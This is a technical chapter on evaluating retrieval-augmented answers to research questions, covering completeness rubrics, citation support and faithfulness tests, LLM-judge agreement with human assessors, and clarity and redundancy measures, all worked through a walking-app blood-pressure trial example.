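### Rubrics drawn from survey articles

Nuggets work well for facts, but a good answer about research often has to compare methods or explain a result. A rubric can list these requirements directly. Writing a rubric takes expertise, and survey articles are a good source of criteria because their authors have already decided what matters in a field.

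*ResearchQA*, a 2025 dataset unrelated to the 2026 test of the same name in earlier sections, is based on about 54,000 survey articles from leading journals and conferences. GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions from individual sections of the surveys, and the dataset's builders removed those that made no sense on their own or that experts would probably answer in very different ways. This left 21,400 questions in 75 fields.

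The same model wrote 160,000 criteria, up to eight per question. Some ask for a particular finding, some for an explanation, and some for a citation of a particular paper. About 61% of them drew on the survey, and the rest came from the model's own knowledge. A judge grades each criterion from 0 (not covered at all) to 4 (completely covered), and

coverage = sum of the grades / (4 × number of criteria).

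A rubric for the walking trial might have four criteria:

| Does the answer... | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| compare the change in blood pressure in the two groups? | 4 | 4 |
| explain why random assignment supports the result? | 1 | 0 |
| explain how the uneven dropouts could distort the result? | 1 | 0 |
| warn that the researchers followed nobody beyond 12 weeks? | 0 | 0 |

Answer A gets 6/16 = 0.38 and Answer B gets 4/16 = 0.25. Answer A scores lower than it did with nuggets because it mentions random assignment without explaining why it matters.

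Thirty-one experts, nearly all of them PhD students, checked a sample of the questions and criteria in eight fields. They judged that 96% of the questions were at least slightly likely to reflect a researcher's needs and that 87% of the criteria deserved a sentence or more. However, they thought leaving out a criterion would make an answer worse only 69% to 74% of the time, depending on how the model had produced the rubric. A very good answer could therefore fall well short of covering every criterion. The checks were also uneven, since 15 of the 31 experts worked on language processing and most of the 75 fields had no expert.

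The researchers then tested 18 systems from 2025 or earlier, asking for answers of about 250 words. Perplexity's deep research system did best, with 75% coverage. No model working from memory or with a simple retrieval step exceeded 70%. Retrieval lowered coverage for all four models tested both with and without it: Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69% to 60%, Qwen3-32B fell from 67% to 61%, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each fell by less than two points. The models had probably seen much of this published material in training, and the retrieved passages may have narrowed their answers.

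The best system's weaknesses varied by type of criterion:

| The criterion asks for | Share not completely covered |
|---|---|
| A citation of a particular paper | 89% |
| A limitation | 52% |
| A comparison | 52% |
| An example | 47% |
| A cause or effect | 46% |
| Anything else | 44% |

The figure for citations stands out partly because of how the test works. When a criterion names one paper, an answer gets no credit for citing another that is just as good, and a 250-word answer can't cite many. Answers did only eight or nine points worse on limitations and comparisons than on ordinary criteria, but these gaps matter more to a reader who wants to know how far to trust a result. The true gaps may be larger, because GPT-4.1 mini, which graded the answers, judged 26% of criteria completely covered in a sample where experts judged only 12% to be. Their average grades differed by only 0.11 on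 the five-point scale, so the overall coverage figures are more trustworthy than those in the table.

The rubrics slightly improved the judge's choices between two answers. Experts agreed with one another 84% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini's choices matched theirs 71% of the time when it was prompted directly, and 74% when the researchers combined its preference with the coverage grades, which closed about a quarter of the gap to expert agreement. GPT-4.1 mini is an old, inexpensive model, so this result doesn't show how much a current one would gain.

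### When a good answer doesn't fit the list

Both methods can penalise an answer for containing something that the writer of the list didn't think of. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) describes an evaluation in which assessors wrote nuggets for reports based on Chinese, Persian and Russian news. Depending on the language, the average report contained 0.55 to 1.89 crucial facts that its sources supported but the list had missed, and two to four less important ones. The lists averaged about 15 nuggets, so one or two missing crucial facts could change a close ranking.

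Mayfield and colleagues deal with this by treating nuggets as opinion rather than fact. A nugget list records what one informed person wanted to know, just as a relevance judgment does in a search test. They advise against penalising any sentence that accurately reflects its citation, because someone else might have counted it as a nugget. Evaluators can also add a missed fact to the list, provided they then rescore every answer. Otherwise the system whose answer they read most carefully gets an advantage.

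An answer can have the right content in a different form from the nugget. For example, "4 mmHg greater than with usual care" gives the main result of the walking trial, but a strict judge might reject it because it doesn't contain the figures 6 and 2. Mayfield and colleagues solve this problem by writing each nugget as a question with a list of acceptable answers. Here the question would be "How much did blood pressure change?", and the list would include both forms. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) gives full credit for any acceptable answer, but only if a citation supports it.

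Completeness is harder to measure for a question about a whole literature, such as whether walking apps lower blood pressure. One good answer might describe five trials, and another might give the pooled result of a meta-analysis. The second answer would get almost no credit if it were scored against a list of facts from the individual trials. A criterion such as "gives the overall size of the effect and how much the trials disagree" would work for both answers. ResearchQA avoided this problem by removing questions with varied answers, so its agreement figures may not hold for open questions like this one.

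Nuggets are therefore the better choice when the documents are few and the question has a definite answer. They are quick to check, and two people can easily see where they disagree. A rubric suits syntheses and explanations, but each criterion takes more judgment to apply. For questions that need both facts and an explanation, such as the one about the walking app, evaluators can use nuggets for the facts and add one or two rubric criteria for the explanation.

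### Relevance, length and depth

Adding text to an answer never lowers its recall, so a system can raise its score by including everything it finds. ResearchQA removed the request for 250 words on a sample of 225 questions. Perplexity's answers grew from 267 words to 1,431, and their coverage rose from 76% to 85%. Answers from OpenAI's o4-mini deep research grew from 268 words to 595, and their coverage rose from 72% to 79%. Experts' answers on similar topics averaged 289 words. Some readers would want the extra coverage, but many would prefer the shorter version. Comparisons of completeness should give every system the same word limit.

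Voorhees dealt with length by giving each answer an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for every nugget it contained. Precision was 1 for an answer within its allowance. For a longer one it was

precision = 1 − (length − allowance) / length.

The final score combined precision P with recall R:

F = (β² + 1)PR / (β²P + R).

Voorhees set β to 5, which makes recall five times as important as precision. Without its citations, Answer A has 183 characters, which is under the 200 allowed for its two full nuggets. Its precision is therefore 1 and its F score 0.51, even though it contains one false sentence and repeats one point. If padding increased the answer to 600 characters, precision would fall to 0.33 but F only to 0.49. With β = 1, the same padding would lower F from 0.67 to 0.40.

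A simpler check is nugget density, the number of nuggets in an answer divided by the number of sentences. It is one of several measures in *Insider Knowledge* (2026). Answer A has two full nuggets in five sentences, for a density of 0.40, and Answer B has one in its only sentence, for a density of 1.00. Low density isn't always a fault. In the RAGTIME track, only 9,485 of the 24,399 sentences that assessors checked mentioned a nugget. Some of the rest must have been padding, but others would have been introductions or useful facts that weren't on the nugget list.

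Relevance can be measured without a list. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* describes one method, used in ScholarQA-CS2, a test of long answers about computer science. An LLM judge flags every irrelevant paragraph, and the score is the share of paragraphs that directly address the question.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) defines relevance by paragraph, so a long paragraph may pass because of one relevant sentence. For short answers, judging each sentence is better. All five sentences in Answer A address the question, so it scores 1.00, as does Answer B. Adding an irrelevant sixth sentence about the extra 1,900 steps a day would lower Answer A's score to 5/6 = 0.83. The false claim about a year counts as relevant because the score doesn't measure accuracy. The relevance score in Ragas doesn't measure accuracy either. A model writes questions that the answer would fit, and the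 software compares their embeddings with that of the original question.

Depth is harder to score because it depends on the reader. Mayfield and colleagues ask the person requesting a report to state what they already know, so the report can leave it out. A cardiologist doesn't need a definition of systolic pressure, for example, but a patient might. The ResearchQA team asked its experts how many sentences each criterion deserved, and evaluators can adapt this by noting the expected depth beside each item on their list. In the walking trial, the number of adults needs only a mention, while the dropouts need a sentence on why the imbalance matters. The judge can then mark each item as too shallow, about right or too detailed, so a developer can see what to change.

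### Retrieval gap or omission

A low completeness score doesn't show which part of the system to fix. To find out, an evaluator can look for each vital nugget in the retrieved passages as well as in the answer:

| In the passages? | In the answer? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both parts worked |
| Yes | No | The generator left it out |
| No | Yes | The generator relied on memory or guessed |
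| No | No | The retriever missed it, or the collection doesn't contain it |

The retriever returned two passages for the walking trial that together contain all four vital nuggets, but the generator fully included only two of those nuggets in Answer A. If the retriever had returned only p1, it would have found two of the four nuggets and the generator would have used both. Answer A's recall would be 0.50 in both cases, but the first case needs a better prompt or generator and the second needs a better search.

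The passages to check are those that reached the generator's prompt, since a step after retrieval may have dropped some of what the retriever found. It also helps to classify each missing fact separately, because one answer can have both a retrieval gap and an omission. *RAGExplorer* (2026) runs an ordered series of checks and assigns each wrong answer a single main cause, which makes failures easy to count across many questions but hides one of the problems when an answer has both.

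*CoverageBench* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) measures subtopic recall, the share of a topic's nuggets that appear in the top search results, on 334 topics from seven existing collections. On the NeuCLIR topics, adding a reranker left the relevance score almost unchanged (0.819 before and 0.821 after), but subtopic recall in the top 20 results fell from 0.84 to 0.79. The reranker had apparently favoured documents with overlapping content.

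In Samuel and colleagues' tests on questions from the TREC 2024 RAG track, the top 20 passages from the best setup contained 94% of the nuggets. NIST's assessors had found only about a third of the nuggets fully present in the answers submitted to that track. The comparison is rough, because the retriever was newer than the systems that produced those answers, and Samuel and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to decide which passages contained which nuggets. It still suggests that generators left out a lot of information that a good search could have given them. The word limit doesn't explain this well, since about 14 short facts fit easily into 400 words.

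Another way to separate the two problems is to run the generator twice, once with the retrieved pages and once with the pages known to contain the answer. *VELD-QA* (2026) did this for questions about long documents, measuring accuracy instead of completeness. When the search found every necessary page, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than when they were given just the right pages. When the search missed one, they scored 35 to 39 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, scored 20 points lower even when the search found every necessary page, usually because it cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. For the strongest current models, then, a wrong answer to this kind of question is a reason to check the search first.

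Retrieving more passages can help fill a gap, but only up to a point. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, longer lists of passages were more likely to include the evidence, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number of passages and then declined. *Re:CAP* (2026) adds that retrieving more results for the same query only extends the region the query already reaches, so some documents remain out of reach at any practical depth.

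Gaps in the retrieved passages can also make a generator more likely to give a wrong answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which the rate of wrong answers was 10.2% with no passages and 66.1% with passages that didn't contain enough information. It therefore proposes checking whether the passages are sufficient before the generator answers, so the system can search again or decline to answer.

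None of these checks can detect a fact missing from both the passages and the evaluator's list. For important questions, someone should search the collection again using different words, or show the list to a colleague who knows the papers and ask what is missing from it.

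## Checking citations and explanations

A reader who has only the answer, with no list of nuggets to compare it with, has to check it by following its citations. A citation is the most common form of explanation in a RAG system, but "explainability" can also refer to a highlighted passage, a stated reason, or an account of what caused the model's output:

| Explanation | Example for "Systolic pressure fell 6 mmHg with the app" | What a reader can check |
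|---|---|---|
| Pointer to the source | "[p1]", or the title of the paper | Whether the source supports the claim, once the reader finds the right place in it |
| Highlighted passage | The sentence in p1 that gives both results | Whether that sentence supports the claim |
| Stated reason | "This trial is reliable because it was randomised" | Whether the trial was randomised, but not whether the system chose it for that reason |
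| Account of the cause | "The model took the figure from p1, not from its training data" | Nothing, without experiments on the model |

A model generates its stated reasons in the same way as the rest of the answer, so they can sound sensible without describing what the model did. Mangold and Hoffmann had a similar difficulty with "model clarity", the item they dropped. Pointers and highlights are more useful because a reader can compare them with the paper.

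A correct citation can be useless if it doesn't support the part of the answer that matters. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone asking how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", and none to "three months". The average citation score could be high even though the one fact the person wanted has no source. Before calculating any score, evaluators should therefore check that the claims that answer the question have citations.

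### Citation precision and recall

TREC's RAG track grades each cited passage as giving full, partial or no support to its sentence, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, define two scores:

weighted precision = sum of the weights / number of citations judged

weighted recall = sum of the weights / number of sentences in the answer.

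A sentence without a citation counts as having no support, so it lowers recall but not precision. For Answer A, the labels are:

| Sentence | Citation | Support | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pressure fell 6 mmHg with the app and 2 mmHg with usual care | p1 | Full | 1 |
| 2. The trial randomised 120 adults | p1 | Full | 1 |
| 3. The benefit lasted a year | p2 | None | 0 |
| 4. Pressure fell more with the app than without it | p1 | Full | 1 |
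| 5. Some participants dropped out | None | None | – |

Answer A's precision is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75 and its recall is 3/5 = 0.60. Answer B scores 1.00 on both. If sentence 5 of Answer A cited p2, both of Answer A's scores would be 0.80.

Citation precision and citation recall should be reported together. If the system deleted the citation from sentence 3 and left the false claim in place, precision would rise to 1.00 while recall stayed at 0.60. Neither score measures what an answer omits. In the 2025 track, Upadhyay and colleagues had people judge the citations of the most complete run, which scored only 0.36 for both precision and recall.

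### Several citations, several claims

A sentence in the 2024 track could cite up to 20 passages, but the assessors had time to judge only the first. This affects scores when the evidence for a sentence is spread across several passages. Suppose an answer states that "pressure fell 6 mmHg with the app, but 16 people left the app group [p1][p2]", and each passage supports half of the sentence. Judging only p1 gives a weight of 0.5, although the two passages together fully support the sentence.

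Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, handle this better. Under their rules, a sentence counts towards recall if its citations together fully support it. A partly supporting citation counts as correct for precision if the citations together support the whole sentence and none of them does so alone. The example would get 1.00 for both precision and recall. If the sentence cited p1, p2 and an irrelevant paper, recall would still be 1.00 but precision would be 2/3, or 0.67. The penalty is fair because the reader would waste time on the third source. These rules suit literature syntheses, where a sentence often combines results from several papers.

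Judging each claim separately avoids most partial labels. Answer A has six claims, five of them with a citation, and the cited passages support four. Precision is therefore 4/5 = 0.80 and recall 4/6 = 0.67. These scores differ little from the sentence scores, but claim-level checking also shows which part of a compound sentence lacks support. The checker must decide which claims a citation covers, since a marker at the end of a sentence could apply to everything before it or only to the last clause. Liu and colleagues kept to whole sentences partly because claims had no clear linguistic definition. Checking sentences is simpler and more reproducible for a large comparison of systems, but checking claims is better for an answer that someone will act on.

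Evaluators also need a rule about which sentences require citations. TREC counts every sentence, so an introductory remark can lower recall. Liu and colleagues first removed the few sentences that made no statement about the outside world, such as a question to the user. They still required citations for obvious facts, because readers differ in what they find obvious. This is a sensible rule for research answers too.

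Citing a whole paper causes a different problem, because the citation can be correct but very slow to check. Mayfield and colleagues write that citations typically point to an entire document. The TREC assessors had passages of roughly 500 to 1,000 characters to read, but someone with a 40-page report and no page number may give up, or find a similar figure for a different group and wrongly accept the claim.

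It helps if the judge gives each citation its usual support label and separately records whether it leads to a passage, a page or only a document. Liu and colleagues had their annotators copy out the smallest set of sentences that supported each judgment. Doing this makes the label easy for a second person to check and prevents the judge from approving a paper just because it is about the right subject.

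### How well people and models agree on support

Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with NIST's assessors on answers from 45 runs. For 22 questions, the assessors labelled 6,742 pairs of a sentence and its cited passage without seeing GPT-4o's labels. Their labels matched GPT-4o's on 56% of the pairs. Based on the published counts, about 34% would match by chance, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.33.

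GPT-4o's ratings were more lenient than the assessors'. It rated 18% of the pairs as having no support, compared with 35% for the assessors. Many of the disagreements involved partial support. In 15% of all pairs, GPT-4o chose "partial" where the assessor chose "none".

For another 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. People are more likely to accept a label that has been suggested to them, so the rise doesn't show that GPT-4o was more accurate on those questions. Evaluators testing a judge model should therefore hide its labels from the people who check it.

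The human labels were not a reliable standard either. Thakur and colleagues had another person label 537 disputed pairs from scratch. For pairs from the first 22 questions, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. For the other 14 questions, the figures were 52% and 37%. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people. That seems too strong, since this person still disagreed with GPT-4o on about half of the pairs. One person's habits may also have affected the result, as this person labelled half of the pairs "full support", while the original assessors labelled 47% "no support" and GPT-4o labelled about half "partial support".

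Checking with another model would not have resolved this. Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o much more than with the original assessors, but that may simply be because both models tend to choose "partial".

People and models also made different mistakes. Assessors missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes approved a sentence that the passage didn't support, perhaps because they already believed it. GPT-4o overlooked the ends of sentences, confused similar terms such as "police" and "security specialists", and gave partial credit when a passage only shared a theme with the sentence being checked. Sentences in scientific writing often end with conditions ("in adults under 40", "after 12 weeks"), so missing them would be a serious fault when judging research answers.

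Automatic labels are more dependable for ranking systems. In the 2024 comparison, Kendall's tau between the two rankings of runs was above 0.79. The 2025 track used a newer judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on 17 questions. Upadhyay and colleagues found that it again ranked the runs much as people did, but scored nearly every run higher than they did. One run's precision was 0.41 with human labels and 0.68 with the model's. An evaluator can reasonably use such a judge to choose between two systems, but not to decide whether a system has reached a fixed standard such as 0.70.

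For a small set of research answers, a person should read every citation that the model labels "partial". Asking the model to quote the supporting words also helps, since checking a quotation is quicker than searching the passage again.

### Whether the model used the source

A passage can support a claim that the model didn't take from it. If the walking trial were famous, a model could reproduce the fall of 6 mmHg from its training data, then cite p1 because the same figure appears there. The answer would look the same as one written from the passage.

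Wallat and colleagues call this "post-rationalisation". They count a citation as faithful only if the retriever supplied the document, the document supports the statement, and the document influenced what the model wrote. Faithfulness usually requires only that the passages support the claim. Some systems cannot meet the stricter definition because they finish the answer first and then search separately for sources to attach.

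Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 2024 model from Cohere that its developers had trained for RAG. They took short cited phrases from its answers to general-knowledge questions, added each phrase to a different document, and ran the question again. A bare phrase such as "Emperor penguin" proves nothing about which penguin is the biggest, so a model that relied on evidence should not have cited the altered document for it. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document this often:

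| Document to which the researchers added the phrase | Cited for the phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document that the model had not cited before | 57% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The experiment shows that the model often attached citations by matching words. The 57% is not an estimate of how many ordinary citations are post-rationalised, because the researchers had planted the matching words. Some of the altered documents may also have offered partial evidence, since adding "Emperor penguin" to a relevant document about large penguins makes it more informative. Partial evidence is a less convincing explanation for the 12% for random documents.

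van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. They asked it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts changed its decision to cite. Early in the process, the model relied heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. Its internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. The decision to cite can therefore run alongside the writing of the answer instead of following from it.

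If larger models use similar shortcuts, a system could cite a paper for a claim about a drug just because the paper mentions the drug. It is therefore worth checking whether a cited passage supports the sentence's finding or only shares names with it. But the evidence comes from one small model answering single-fact questions, so it can't show how often this happens in answers about research.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) give the best estimate of how often models answer from memory despite having the right passages, in *Cited but Unused*. They changed a number, usually a date, wherever it appeared in the retrieved passages, then asked the question again and checked whether the answer gave the original or the changed number. Across six open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of classifiable claims came from memory, depending on the model. Within the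 Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. In the four larger models, at least 89% of the claims from memory had citations, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

Models answer from memory more often when the false number is less believable. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by only two to five years, the two models they tested answered from memory 4.6% and 8.5% of the time. When they moved dates by 120 years or more, the figures were 16.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgment, so the smaller changes give a better estimate of how often models wrongly ignore the source. The largest Qwen model gave a more helpful answer in about a quarter of cases, reporting the altered number but warning that the source appeared to be wrong.

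Abbas and colleagues also conclude that checking support can't detect claims a model makes from memory, because the model chooses a citation that agrees with what it has written. Their test doesn't fit this explanation, because after the change the cited passages contained a different number from the answer. A good support check would have rejected the citation. The automatic checkers they used, which were much smaller than current LLM judges, did no better than chance because they missed the contradiction. The result is evidence against those checkers, but not against checking support in general.

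For someone checking a single claim, whether the cited document supports it matters more than where the model got it. If p1 reports a fall of 6 mmHg, it is good evidence for that figure even if the model generated the figure from its training data. It becomes more important to know whether the model used the document when the document is likely to differ from the training data. If the journal had corrected the fall to 4 mmHg, a system that answered from its training data would still report 6 mmHg and cite the corrected paper.

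A research group can run the same test on copies of its own papers with the numbers altered. The false numbers should be believable, and any original numbers in the titles must be replaced too. Abbas and colleagues at first left the original numbers in passage titles, where the models could still read them. This roughly doubled the rate at which the models appeared to answer from memory.

### What citations do to readers

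Liu and colleagues showed early on that an answer can seem good even when its citations are poor. They collected answers from the search products Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. The average answer scored 4.48 out of 5 for fluency and 4.50 for usefulness, but citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and only 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. These figures no longer describe any current product.

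Raters tended to find products with less accurate citations more useful. YouChat had the lowest citation precision (63.6%) and the highest usefulness rating (4.62), while Bing Chat had the highest precision (89.5%) and the lowest rating (4.34). The correlation across the four products was −0.96, but four products are too few to establish a general rule. Liu and colleagues suggest that the pattern arose because Bing Chat often copied closely from its sources, which made its citations accurate but sometimes left the question unanswered. The raters also judged usefulness before they checked any citations. Evaluators who want first impressions should keep this order but ask about usefulness again after the check.

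In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) later collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public on which of two answers to their own questions they preferred. People tended to prefer the answer with more citations. For a sample of about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to judge whether each citation supported its claim. In their statistical model of people's preferences, irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large an advantage as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285).

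Researchers seem less impressed by the number of citations. *SciArena* (2025), which collected researchers' votes between answers to scientific questions, found a much weaker preference for more citations and a clear one for relevant, correctly attributed citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 of these comparisons, allowing for the length and content of the answers. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one whose sources were more diverse by the same measure was 1.8 points more likely to win. The pattern was similar in 169 comparisons from the 2025 ResearchQA dataset, where judges also tended to reject answers whose citations didn't match their reference list.

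The difference between the public and researchers is plausible, since researchers are used to following references and had access to the sources. But the questions and systems also differed, and the effects among researchers were small. All four LLM judges that Hou and colleagues tested favoured diverse sources more strongly than people did, and one was 12.8 points less likely to choose the answer with more citations. None of these judges could open the sources, so their preferences show little about whether an answer's citations are good.

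None of these studies can show that irrelevant citations cause people to trust an answer, because answers with many citations may also be better in ways the researchers didn't measure. An experiment to test this would give people the same text with supporting citations, irrelevant citations or none, and ask how much they trust each claim before and after opening the sources. Until someone has run that experiment on answers about research documents, a high preference score shouldn't count as evidence of good citations.

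### Testing an explanation by using it

The most direct way to test an explanation is to measure whether it helps readers find and confirm a claim, how long this takes, and whether they notice when the claim is wrong. Asking people whether an explanation seems helpful isn't enough, because an irrelevant citation can also seem helpful.

To run the test, an evaluator prepares two versions of each answer, one correct and one with a planted error. For the walking trial, the correct version might include "The researchers followed nobody beyond 12 weeks [p2]", and the other "The benefit lasted a year [p2]". Each reader sees only one version of an answer and doesn't know how many answers contain errors. Some readers get citations to the whole paper, and others get the same citations with a passage highlighted as support. For a planted error, the system should highlight whatever passage it would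 normally offer as support.

The evaluator then records four things for each type of explanation:

- the share of correct claims that readers confirm and can point to in the source
- the median time they take
- the share of planted errors they catch
- the share of correct claims they wrongly reject.

Time means little without the other three measures, since the fastest reader may be one who trusts every citation. Wrong rejections matter because a reader who rejects everything will catch every error. Liu and colleagues' annotators took about four minutes to rate each answer and check all its citations. That is a rough guide for short answers based on web pages, but answers based on research papers will probably take longer to check.

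The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as a lost hedge, a wrong population, or a citation to a passage that is on the right subject but doesn't support the claim. An omission is also worth planting. A highlight on the results in p1 makes the fall of 6 mmHg quick to confirm, but it may discourage readers from looking at p2, where they would learn that 16 people left the app group. A highlight could therefore help readers check single claims and still leave them too confident in the answer as a whole.

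Even a modest test of highlights needs a fair number of checks. Suppose 20 readers each see ten answers, five with a planted error, and half of the readers get highlights. Each group has 50 chances to catch an error. If readers with highlights catch 35 errors and the others catch 25, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 39. The true uncertainty is larger because each reader checks several answers and each answer is checked by several readers. This result would be a good reason to keep the highlights, though it wouldn't reliably show how much they help.

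## Measuring coherence, clarity and redundancy

An answer can be accurate, complete and well cited and still be hard to use. It may repeat itself, leave the main result hard to find, or rely on terms the reader doesn't know. These faults do less harm than a false claim, but they are harder to rate consistently because raters disagree about what "coherent" or "clear" means.

### A question for each quality

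It helps to ask about features that two raters can both point to in the text. These questions and anchors suit an answer of about five sentences, and the counts would need to be higher for a longer one.

| Quality | Question for the rater | 5 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | Does each sentence follow from the ones before it, without contradicting them? | Every step follows | One step is out of order or in conflict | The reader has to rearrange the answer to follow it |
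| Consistent style | Do tone, terms and layout stay the same? | Same throughout | One unexplained change | Reads like several texts joined together |
| Clear language | Would the intended reader understand each sentence the first time? | Every sentence | All but one | Few or none |
| Placement | How soon does the main finding appear? | At the start | In the middle | At the end, or inside a sentence about something else |
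| Redundancy | How much of the answer tells the reader nothing new? | None of it | One sentence | A third or more |

Consistent style includes using the same term for the same thing. If an answer switches between "systolic pressure", "SBP" and "the upper reading", a reader may wonder whether the trial measured three different things.

The qualities are separate only if an answer can do well on one and badly on another:

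| Answer about the walking trial | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| "Pressure fell 6 mmHg with the app and 2 mmHg without it. The app therefore made no difference." | Clear language | Logical coherence |
| "Pressure fell more with the app. But loads of people bailed on it!" | Placement | Consistent style |
| "SBP reduction favoured the intervention arm, although differential attrition may inflate the estimate." | Logical coherence | Clear language, for a patient |
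| "The trial randomised 120 adults. It lasted 12 weeks. Pressure fell more with the app." | Clear language | Placement |
| "Pressure fell 6 mmHg with the app. That is, it came down by 6 mmHg." | Consistent style | Redundancy |

Answer A does fairly well on these scales. Its style is uniform, its language is clear to a researcher, and it opens with the main result. It gets a 3 for redundancy because of its fourth sentence, and perhaps a 3 for coherence because the "therefore" in that sentence refers to the first sentence, with two unrelated points in between. The false claim that the benefit lasted a year doesn't lower its scores. This is correct because these scales don't measure accuracy, but it also means the scores aren't enough on their own to evaluate an answer.

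The list leaves out fluency. Gienapp and colleagues also exclude it from language clarity because, they argue, models already write as fluently as people. Fluency is also easy to define badly. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judge models, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3.5, rated 320 summaries. Their agreement with experts, where 0 is chance level, was 0.50 and 0.59 for coherence but −0.42 and −0.11 for fluency. One likely reason is that the fluency criterion asked for no formatting problems but every summary was in lower case, so the judges may have penalized missing capitals that the experts ignored. Crowd workers also disagreed with the experts about fluency (−0.39), so better models alone wouldn't solve this.

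### Readability formulas

The oldest automatic measure of clarity is the reading ease formula that Rudolf Flesch published in 1948:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words).

Most texts score between 0 and 100, and plain English scores about 60 to 70. The formula assumes that short sentences and short words are easier to read. This is often true, but technical terms distort the result:

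| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure fell more with the app than without it. | 10 | 12 | 95 |
| Systolic pressure fell more with the app than without it. | 10 | 14 | 78 |
| The sham arm had no washout. | 6 | 7 | 102 |

Replacing "blood" with "systolic" lowers the score by 17 points, although any cardiologist would find "systolic" just as easy to read and more precise. A long term also lowers the score every time it appears, even though the reader only has to learn it once. The last sentence scores best, but few people outside clinical research would know that it describes a group given a fake treatment, with no break between treatments to let earlier effects fade.

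Software may also miscount the syllables in units. It may count "mmHg" as one syllable, although a person reading it aloud would say "millimetres of mercury", which has eight. The formula uses only counts, so shuffling the ten words of the first sentence would leave its score at 95.

Reading ease is therefore a poor way to compare answers on different subjects. It is more useful for comparing two versions of the same answer, because they share most of their technical terms. Even then, average sentence length gives much of the same information and is easier to act on.

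### Counting repetition

The simplest check for repetition compares sentences and flags pairs that are too similar. It works for near-copies but often fails on research findings, because different results tend to have the same wording. Take three claims from Answer A:

- Systolic pressure fell 6 mmHg with the app.
- Systolic pressure fell 2 mmHg with usual care.
- Pressure therefore fell more with the app than without it.

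The first two claims share five of their eight words (63%), but they are separate results and the answer should include both. The third claim is redundant, even though it shares only five of its ten words with the first (50%). Comparing embeddings instead of words would catch more paraphrases, but the first two claims would probably still score as very similar.

Counting duplicate claims works better. The evaluator splits the answer into claims, as for a faithfulness check, and asks of each one whether the earlier claims already state or imply it. Then

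redundancy = repeated claims / all claims.

For Answer A this is 1/6 = 0.17. Counting sentences gives 1/5 = 0.20, and counting words gives 10/38 = 0.26. The word-based figure best reflects how much of the reader's time the repetition takes, but any of the three is acceptable if the evaluator uses the same one for every system.

Whether a claim counts as repeated depends on the claims before it. The figures 6 and 2 imply that pressure fell more with the app, so saying this after giving them is redundant. If Answer A had opened with the general statement, the figures would have added new information, and most readers would have found the answer better organised.

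Some repetition is useful. A literature synthesis of 40 claims can reasonably end with a summary of the four most important ones, and a warning may need repeating beside the recommendation it limits. One test is whether deleting the repeat would make the answer worse. Answer A fails this test, since readers don't need a reminder after three sentences. For the synthesis, the evaluator could report that 4 of 44 claims (0.09) were repeats and that all four were in the summary. The evaluator still needs to check the summary for accuracy, because it may leave out a hedge that was in the body.

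Placement can also be scored automatically. Gienapp and colleagues suggest multiplying the value of each statement by the probability that the reader reaches it. If 80% of readers continue after each sentence, a main finding in the first sentence counts in full and one in the fourth counts for 0.8³ = 0.51. The standard logarithmic discount in search evaluation would give 0.43. Since the right discount for generated answers is unknown, reporting which sentence contains the main finding is probably enough.

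### Prompts that mix several qualities

An LLM judge can consider meaning, which the formulas can't, but only if its prompt covers one thing. Many published prompts cover several. *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering* (Yamada, Ikeda and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that won an award at a competition in December 2025. The paper defines clarity as logical coherence and fluency, but its clarity prompt covers much more. The prompt requires marked sections and a strong logical flow, and penalises overlap between points, ambiguity and conversational filler. It also includes instructions to stick to the criterion and then not to overlook flaws "including factual inaccuracies, irrelevance, poor reasoning, shallow content, or stylistic issues".

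With this prompt, Answer A would get a single score from 0 to 10 covering its repeated point, its vague last sentence and its false claim about a year. A developer who saw a 5 wouldn't know which of the three problems to fix.

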